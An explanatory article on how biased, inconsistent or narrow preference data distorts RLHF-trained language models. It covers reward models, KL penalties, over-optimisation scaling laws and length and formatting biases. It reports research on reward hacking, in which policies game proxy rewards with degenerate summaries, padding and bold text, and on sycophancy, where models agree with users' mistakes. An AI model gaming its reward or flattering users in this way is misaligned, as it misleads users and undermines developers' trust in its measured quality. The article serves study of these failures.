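# How flawed preference data distorts what AI models learn and erodes behaviour the feedback never measured

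## How models are trained on preference judgments

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers a person, or a model standing in for a person, judged better. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these records late in training, after the model has learned to continue text and imitate sample answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, on the judgments so that it can score any answer. They then adjust the language model until its answers score highly.

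RLHF helped turn models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions. It also passes flaws in the preference judgments on to the model. If raters favour long answers, contradict one another or see only a few kinds of task, the trained model can pick up unwanted habits and lose useful ones that were never scored. A rater here is anyone whose judgment enters the preference data, whether a paid annotator or a user clicking a thumbs-up button. The policy is the language model being trained, and the base policy is the same model before preference training.

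### From comparisons to a score

People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, gives this as a core reason comparisons work so well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), adds that questions of tone, safety and creativity rarely have one correct answer that a model could imitate.

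Some rating screens let people compare two answers on an eight-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the result to a single bit before training, which records only which answer won. Both answers may be wrong, and the winner merely less so. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of several models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, said that this was correct as of its last update, and advised the user to check recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, which was more up to date but also longer, more formal and more cautious, and the record doesn't show which of these qualities led to that choice.

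Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the whole process for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate. The contractors then worked through a second set of 33,000 prompts, ranking four to nine answers to each. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so the second set produced many more comparisons than it had prompts.

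To turn pairs into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of half a point gives 62%, one point 73% and two points 88%. The probabilities depend only on differences, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change them, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set zero at the average score of the contractors' own sample answers.

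The reward model itself is normally a language model whose last, word-predicting layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the average of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs, which makes the recorded winners as probable as possible under the formula. Liu and colleagues note that if the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers. A feature that helps to predict the winner gets a positive weight, whatever the reason for the connection. If accurate answers in the data also tend to be long, and the model represents length more readily than accuracy, length can get some of the weight that accuracy should have received. The result is a superficial preference, a tendency to give high scores for a surface feature that accompanied approval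 in the data, apart from what made the answers good. This can arise even when every rater judged carefully.

### From a score to a changed model

With a reward model in hand, the developers could simply push the policy towards the highest score available. They avoid this because the score is a proxy, a measured stand-in for quality, and it is reliable only for answers resembling those that raters compared. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, name two further dangers: the policy's answers may lose their variety, or shrink to a single high-scoring reply. The usual objective therefore sets the score against a penalty for distance from the base policy:

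maximise: average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ base policy)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes each answer than the base policy did. It is zero when the two behave identically and grows as they part. The number β sets the optimisation strength. A large β makes the penalty cheap and allows a long move from the base policy, while a small β holds the policy close. (Rafailov and colleagues, like Ouyang and colleagues, use the letter for the inverse quantity, so that in their formulas a large β means a short leash.)

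In a typical run, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy's parameters in small steps to make high-scoring answers more probable. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

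Developers can also use the reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-N, they draw N answers to the same prompt, score each one and keep the highest-scoring one. Like β, N controls how strongly the reward model influences the output. With a larger N, the chosen answer tends to come from further into the high-scoring tail of the base policy's answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to the KL-limited objective to express an answer's reward through the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the base policy. They put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, which lets developers train the policy directly on preference pairs. Each update makes the winner more probable and the loser less so, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the policy currently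 ranks the wrong way round. Because DPO aims at the same ideal policy as RLHF, leaving out the reward model does not protect against faulty judgments.

In current practice, preference training is one stage among several. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe at Amazon. Mathematical reasoning and coding come early, because automatic checks can verify the results. Preference training deals with open-ended quality, where no such check exists, so a model acts as the judge. The team put this stage last because a policy can game that kind of reward most easily. The stage raised the win rate on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. Other developers do without preference training. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2's developers trained the language model only on prompts whose answers a program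 could check, to avoid a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the training signal.

Outsiders can seldom inspect the judgments used to train a given model. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. Lambert also estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000. Many teams use ratings by other models instead of human judgments.

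### Three faults in the data

Preference data is biased when raters consistently favour some feature of an answer for a reason other than its quality. Lambert mentions the opening words of an answer, its length, its formatting and its agreement with the user's stated beliefs. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct than agreement, which reflects human weaknesses that labelling instructions often fail to mention. Instructions can also introduce bias. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data for InstructGPT, but OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues describe the latter two as what they really cared about. Collecting more votes from the same raters under the same instructions does not remove a bias, but only lets the reward model estimate it more precisely.

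Inconsistency means that the same question receives different verdicts, either from two raters or from one rater on two occasions. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between two answers at random. Ouyang and colleagues considered this quite high, and researchers in earlier work on summaries had agreed with each other at about the same rate, 73%. Even so, another rater would have judged more than a quarter of the comparisons differently. Random errors mainly shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores, whereas lasting differences of taste mean that the model uses one scale for people who want different things.

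Coverage is narrow when the data come from few kinds of people, tasks or answers. The InstructGPT data were over 96% English, and the prompts came mostly from customers trying out OpenAI's models on one website. Ouyang and colleagues state that the procedure fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. In their tests, reward models predicted the choices of contractors left out of the training data 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for contractors who were in it. The small drop suggests that the reward models had not simply memorised individual tastes. But all these contractors had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions, so we can't tell from this test how a wider public would have judged. A gap in coverage is also easy to overlook, because a reward model returns a score for any answer, even if no rater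 ever saw that kind of question.

### How training changes behaviour that nobody scored

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how a policy's behaviour changes when training against a finished reward model succeeds completely, whatever the reward model's faults. The paper is about sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the cost of accuracy, and part of it traces how raters' leaning towards agreement becomes a reward for agreeing. Its first theorem applies to any behaviour, not only sycophancy.

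It begins with the exact solution of the KL-limited objective. For a given prompt, the ideal trained policy assigns to each answer y the probability

π_trained(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z.

Training multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by the weight exp(β r(y)), then divides by Z, the average weight, so that the probabilities add up to one. An answer that the base policy would never give keeps a probability of zero, and the others become more or less likely according to their scores.

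Now let g(y) be any bounded property of an answer. It could be 1 if the answer contains an admission of doubt and 0 if not. Theorem 1 gives the change in its average:

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, exp(β r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance under the base policy. It is positive if answers with more of the property tend to have higher weights, negative if they tend to have lower weights, and zero if there is neither tendency. The proof starts from the average of g after training, which is the base policy's average of the product of g and the weight, divided by Z. Subtracting the original average of g and putting both terms over Z leaves the definition of covariance in the numerator.

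Training can raise or lower the level of the property g even if raters never noticed it and it has no effect on the reward. This happens when the base policy tends to show g in answers that score well or badly for some other reason. The level of g stays the same only if g has no covariance with the weights.

For behaviours that an answer either shows or does not, Shapira and colleagues derive a more concrete formula. The change equals the share of answers with the behaviour, times the share without it, times the difference between the two groups' average weights, divided by Z. A behaviour that the base policy shows almost always or almost never on a prompt can therefore change little there, while one that it shows about half the time can change most. When β is small, the change is roughly β times the covariance of the behaviour with the reward, so its direction depends on which group has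 the higher average reward. When β is large, the exponential weight magnifies the highest rewards, and a few answers with extremely high rewards can reverse that direction. A developer who sees a harmless drift under light training therefore cannot assume that stronger training will move the behaviour the same way.

The same reasoning holds for best-of-N, where an answer's weight is the proportion of base answers that score no higher than it, raised to the power N − 1. The change in behaviour is N times the covariance between the behaviour and this weight.

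### An invented example

In a made-up example, 30% of the base policy's answers to a prompt have some stylistic feature, such as a cheerful opening line, and the reward model scores those answers 0.5 higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to raters choosing a styled answer over an otherwise equal plain one 62 times in 100. Stating uncertainty does not affect the reward, but it occurs in only 20% of the styled answers and 60% of the plain ones, or 48% overall. The developers train with β = 2, so each styled answer has a weight of exp(2 × 0.5) = e, about 2.72, against 1 for each plain answer.

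| Kind of answer | Share before | Weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styled, states uncertainty | 6% | 2.72 | 10.8% |
| Styled, states none | 24% | 2.72 | 43.0% |
| Plain, states uncertainty | 42% | 1 | 27.7% |
| Plain, states none | 28% | 1 | 18.5% |

Training multiplies the odds of the stylistic feature by e, which raises its share from 30% to about 54%. Statements of uncertainty fall from 48% to about 38%, although no rater objected to them. Theorem 1 gives the same drop directly. The covariance between stating uncertainty and the weight is −0.144, and dividing it by the average weight of 1.515 gives a drop of about 9.5 percentage points.

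Styled answers still admit doubt 20% of the time and plain ones 60%, but the policy now produces more styled answers, so it admits doubt less often overall. Measuring either style separately would not show this loss, and neither would the average reward, which goes up.

The raters preferred the feature only mildly, with odds of 62 to 38, or about 1.65 to 1. Training with β = 1 would have multiplied the odds of the feature by that same 1.65. With β = 2, the odds are multiplied by the square of 1.65, so the trained policy exaggerates the preference in the data. Raising β to 4 would bring the feature to 76% of answers and reduce statements of uncertainty to about 30%. Best-of-N with four draws and the same scores would produce almost identical figures. However strongly the developers optimize, the rate of uncertainty statements in this example cannot fall below 20%, which is the rate among styled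 answers.

### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any answer, separately for each prompt, which amounts to unlimited model capacity. It also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, and a network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one question can change the answers to another. Chang and colleagues similarly note that every later stage of their recipe updates the same parameters, and that putting a stage early does not protect its gains. The theorem therefore explains why side effects are possible on the prompts used in preference training, but it does not predict how far they spread to other tasks.

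Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted direction of change on questions in which the user stated a mistaken belief. They sorted the prompts by whether a reward model gave a higher average score to answers that agreed with the user or to answers that corrected them, then applied best-of-N. As N grew, agreement became more frequent on prompts where the reward model favoured it and less frequent on the others. Because they had measured the scores on answers from a different model, the test shows that the direction can carry over from one model to another. It is weaker evidence about full training, because the covariance formula holds exactly for best-of-N without assuming a perfect optimiser. After PPO training, a version of the model agreed with users' mistakes more often than before, as the researchers had expected, but this is a single comparison and does not check the size of the effect.

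The theorem also holds whether the reward model is accurate or badly mistaken. It does not establish how the score relates to real quality once the policy has moved towards answers that were rare in the raters' comparisons.

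## Over-optimising a reward model, from Reddit summaries to scaling laws

Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy reward, the score being maximised, but lowers the quality it is meant to measure. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave an early and clear demonstration with human raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or fragments of words).

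### Summaries that raters stopped liking

The researchers filtered a public collection of about three million posts down to 123,169, around two-thirds of which were about relationships. They hired raters through a freelancing site and two labelling firms, paid them by the hour, trained them on shared examples and dismissed the weakest performers. The raters compared 64,832 pairs of summaries. Most pairs went to only one rater. When several raters judged the same pair, they agreed 72% of the time. On one subset, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. This was careful work by the standards of the field, so sloppy rating probably doesn't explain what followed.

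The training succeeded at moderate strength. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

The team then tested how far they could optimise against a reward model. They took an earlier one, trained on about 47,000 comparisons, and trained several policies against it with different KL penalties. Raters compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

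The team published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two policies they adopted. In one post, a 28-year-old man in San Jose said he wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and ended with a profane plea to change this "policy". The summary of a post about a landlord and a broken fridge also contained "stubbornly postponees" and much the same plea. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

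Another of the team's tests suggests where the pleas came from. They added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the posters were not asking for advice. Their final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the altered summary higher about two times in three. Many relationship posts ask for advice, so good summaries of them often end with such a question, and the reward model had probably learned to reward the question itself. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model made the same mistake only about one time in four.

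The researchers also used best-of-N to maximise ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts words shared with a reference summary. Human preference for the summaries peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models.

### A model in place of the raters

Every point on such a curve requires new human ratings, which makes detailed measurement expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treating its score as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the winner. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

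They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning with PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. The proxy score kept climbing, but the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell.

Two formulas fitted the average gold scores well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the base policy, and let R be the gain in gold score over the base policy:

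best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constant a describes the early benefit of optimisation, and b describes how quickly that benefit erodes. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the base policy, because its slope there is infinite.

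Each peak lies where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). The whole gain is lost by d = a/b, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at d = exp(a/b − 1), and its height is b·exp(a/b − 1). The whole gain is lost by d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

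For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of draws. With N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8, so its square root, d, is about 1.35. The table below continues the calculation with invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.2.

| Draws (N) | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
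| 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

In best-of-N, sixteen draws give most of the available gain, and losing all of it would take more draws than any developer could run. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also takes more KL than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or damage, so a safe KL for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher gold score.

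### More comparisons and larger reward models

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, more data raised the gold score and narrowed its gap with the proxy score. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Larger proxies also helped, and the improvement was regular enough to predict. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed with the proxy's size, but b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. By the formula above, a smaller b means a later and higher peak. The policy's size mattered less. Gao and colleagues found that a policy of 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one of 1.2 billion and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL.

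### What a synthetic judge leaves out

The experiment uses a gold model in place of human raters, so it measures only how far a proxy departs from the source of its labels, not any gap between those labels and what people actually want. If raters favour answers that merely look right, their approval can rise while a policy's answers get worse, and that would count as success under the gold score. The gold model's labels were also consistent, unlike those of the OpenAI contractors, and it shared its GPT-3 architecture with the proxies, which may have led to similar errors in both.

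A riddle from the paper, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the difference. With ten draws, the proxy selected "A sponge". With a hundred, it selected a sentence about a tornado, which had a far higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. With 30,000, it selected a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, though most people would surely disagree. Gao and colleagues caution that single questions do not follow the average trend, but a gold model that prefers the pothole to the sponge is only a rough substitute for a human rater.

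Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with human judges, so the synthetic set-up did not create the pattern. But their evidence covers only one task and one reward model, and cannot confirm the exact formulas.

### Why the score fails on unusual answers

Part of the gap between proxy and gold score is ordinary noise. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Selecting answers with high proxy scores selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. The real part is never negative, so this kind of noise can slow the gold score's rise but can't make it fall.

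Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the training comparisons. With no data there to correct it, the reward model scores some answers too low and others far too high. These errors hardly matter at first, because the base policy seldom gives such answers, but optimisation makes the overrated ones common. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the policy can keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. A reward model can therefore do well on held-out comparisons and still be badly wrong about the trained policy's answers.

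In the Reddit project, the larger reward model agreed with human raters 69.7% of the time on pairs of summaries from a model that had only imitated human-written ones. Agreement fell to 62.3% on pairs from the policy trained with feedback. The raters also agreed with one another less often on those pairs (60.4%, down from 70.8%), so at least part of the drop is probably because the pairs were harder to judge.

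*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a small calculation to isolate the effect of where a proxy reward's errors fall. It applies the KL-limited objective described earlier to a handful of possible outputs, with a proxy that overrates two poor outputs the base policy rarely gives. As the KL penalty weakens, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 when the penalty's weight reaches 1/20. A second proxy has the same maximum error, but on an output the base policy already gives often. Even optimisation with a bounded effect on the policy can then lower true reward to about 0.04. Keeping a policy close to its starting point protects only against errors on outputs it rarely gave to begin with.

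A reward model's errors matter most among the highest-scoring answers, because optimisation makes the policy produce more of them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) modelled several patterns of error and found that when the proxy was inaccurate on these answers, the win rate looked acceptable at small KL but collapsed as KL grew.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

Developers use a KL penalty because they assume that a policy close to the base policy cannot go far wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

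Suppose a policy changes its behaviour only enough to score above 1,000 points once in every thousand answers. This raises the average score by at least a point. The resulting KL divergence from the base policy depends on how rare such scores were before. If the chance of exceeding a score t falls exponentially, as exp(−t), a score above 1,000 was almost impossible for the base policy, and the KL divergence is about 1. If the chance falls only as 1/t³, the base policy exceeded 1,000 once in a billion answers, and the divergence is about 0.013. In the second case, if the threshold is higher and the policy exceeds it proportionally less often, the divergence shrinks towards zero while the average score still rises by at least a point.

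If such scores come from errors, the policy has gained almost no real quality. It gives 999 ordinary answers for every one that the reward model wildly overrates, which barely increases the KL penalty. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but doesn't show whether training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

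They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of most samples looked approximately normal, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that would earn extreme scores from the larger model. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by only about 0.026. They searched only a tiny part of all possible sequences, but found no sign that this kind of failure was easy to produce.

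The fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments still needs an explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the score's errors depend on answer quality. In their simplified example, the score is exact for very good and very bad answers, but noisy for those within one standard deviation of average quality. Although the noise is unbiased and light-tailed, mediocre answers with lucky errors get the highest scores, and further selection cannot raise quality more than one standard deviation above average. Capping the score would not fix this problem, although it would fix the one caused by heavy-tailed errors.

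### Stopping early, ensembles and fresh comparisons

The simplest remedy is to stop optimising before the gold score peaks. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty, so the penalty prevented some of the decline without raising the peak. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. A developer needs a measure of quality other than the proxy to choose the stopping point.

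An ensemble scores each output with several reward models, so disagreement among them can serve as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. An ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. With best-of-N, the last two methods showed no over-optimisation, whereas averaging did over-optimise when 25% of the labels were noisy. With PPO, the last two methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

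Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared a single network with three scoring heads with an ensemble of three separate models, and the two reached similar gold scores. Both papers used a gold model to score the results. An ensemble can detect only errors on which its members disagree. If the raters consistently favoured some irrelevant feature, every member can learn to favour it too.

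Fresh comparisons address the lack of data more directly. The developers collect judgments on the current policy's answers, train a new reward model and continue. Stiennon and colleagues worked this way, and their final reward models learned from thousands of comparisons between summaries by earlier trained policies. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and a and b stay the same throughout, the total gain is

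R = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

Fresh data therefore adds b·d·ln k. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight, so each further round adds less. The estimate assumes that distances from successive rounds add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. It must also fail when rounds become very short. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining on new feedback slows over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

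The same decline appears in methods that use no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described how these methods' win rates changed with distance from the base policy. Correcting the objective for answer length did not prevent the decline.

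### Tests on newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with more recent models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3 acted as the judge, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The largest dataset contained 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

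√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation and held across proxy sizes, noisy labels and both ways of optimising that they tried.

Their theory explains the logarithm. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so they can do no more than identify the best of those. If quality is normally distributed, the expected quality of the best of n answers grows only as the square root of ln n. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the ceiling by about 41%. It also raises the useful limit on KL by only about 7. Beyond that limit, the data support no further gain, and moving the policy further risks over-optimisation. The constraint Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-3 models thus persists in newer models, though the judge was again a model.

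*Better Call Reward* (2026) checked a legal-reasoning model against correct answers rather than a gold model. The case bears more on proxy rewards in general than on preference data. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, the proxy reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

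## Longer and more formatted answers

Language models usually write longer answers after RLHF. Researchers had mostly dismissed this as a quirk of the training algorithm, PPO, until Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of RLHF's apparent benefit came from the extra length in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preference data: human ratings of answers to open-ended questions (WebGPT), upvotes from a technical question-and-answer site (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between chat replies (RLCD).

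### How much of the gain came from length

The researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each group. Length can explain very little of an improvement within such a narrow range. They then averaged these improvements and divided by the total rise in reward to get the share of the rise that length does not explain.

| Data | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
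|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The WebGPT figure is rough because PPO more than doubled the length of the answers, so few answers from before and after training fell into the same length group. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers much shorter, the share was still only 15%. On Stack, the answers were already close to the length limit before training, so a higher reward had to come partly from something other than length.

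The win rates in the table are against the model before PPO. For the last column, the researchers discarded the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length L:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The formula is based on length and doesn't depend on what the answer says, yet policies trained on it won about as often as those trained on a learned reward. The judges were OpenAI models prompted to simulate human annotators, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these may favour length themselves. But such a preference can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while answers from the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time.

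The researchers suspect that the KL penalty was responsible. A policy can easily lengthen its answers through repetition, but this moves it far from its starting point, so the penalty may have pushed it towards fuller descriptions instead. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53%. A rising win rate is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned what raters valued, since a formula that does not measure content can produce the same rise.

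### How a slight tilt becomes a strong preference

The preference data only mildly favoured longer answers, which won 55.7% of comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. But when the WebGPT reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length.

Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause by following each comparison through the reward model's training. For most comparisons, the gap between the two answers' scores stayed close to zero, so the model learned little from them. When it confidently favoured one answer, that answer was usually the longer one, both in the pairs it got right and in those it got wrong. It seems to have learned to favour length from a small set of easy examples and then applied that rule everywhere.

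Counterexamples in the data may not weaken this rule much, because a reward model can memorise them one by one and still rely on length for new questions. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found evidence of this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset, with each comparison in 20 of them, and measured how much better the model predicted a comparison when it had trained on it. The model usually predicted the result without having seen the pair if the longer or more complex answer had won, but if the simpler answer had won, it tended to be right only after training on that pair.

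The reward models also learned patterns that came from how the researchers had built the datasets. PRISM contains answers from 21 different language models. The reward models did not have their names but could recognise their writing styles, and they learned to favour the language models that people usually preferred. Their predictions were much worse on unseen comparisons that one of these favoured models lost. In a second dataset, Community, one language model had written all the answers to each prompt. There the reward models did badly on unseen comparisons by people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or choice of topics, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

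A developer who tests a reward model on more data from the same source will not notice such shortcuts, because they also work on that data. Verhoeven and colleagues used small reward models, with 1 billion parameters, but a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. They found associations but did not alter the models' internal representations to establish causes.

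### A few hundred pairs with lists

Formatting is even easier for a policy to change than length. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) counted seven features in preference data, including bold text, lists, emojis, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". In about 50,000 human votes, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. Both people and GPT-4 favoured bold text, lists and exclamation marks, though GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not.

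Such counts cannot separate formatting from content, so the researchers removed a given feature from answers that had it, creating pairs that differed only in that feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time, with ties counted as half. In one case, the question was how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers were correct, and GPT-4 initially preferred the one with more rigorous notation, but it switched to the other after the researchers put parts of that answer in bold.

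They then tested how little data it takes to create such a bias. They removed every comparison containing lists from a training set and trained a reward model on the rest. It was almost neutral, scoring the version with a list higher in 51% of test pairs. Next they added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list. When these made up 0.7% of the data, which is a few hundred pairs, the reward model scored the version with a list higher 77.5% of the time. Even at 0.14%, it did so 71.5% of the time.

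The Bradley-Terry formula helps to explain why so few pairs had so much influence. The two answers in each added pair differed in little besides the list, so the reward model could fit the preference only by scoring lists higher. The other 99% of the data contained no lists, so it could not correct that score. Ordinary preference data contain mixed evidence about lists, so a few hundred ordinary comparisons would probably have a weaker effect. The experiment shows that a few pairs can strongly affect how a reward model scores a feature that the rest of its data does not cover.

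With this kind of reward model, best-of-N selected more formatted answers as N grew. When the reward model was trained to reward both features, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Training the policy had a larger effect. The next table shows results for a model that initially rarely used bold text, before and after training against reward models with injected biases. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 rates a model's answers above a reference model's, adjusted for length.

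| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27% | 10% | 77% |
| DPO, one round | 4% | 45% | 21% | 79% |
| DPO, three rounds | 27% | 56% | 33% | 81% |
| PPO | 23% | 47% | 29% | 74% |

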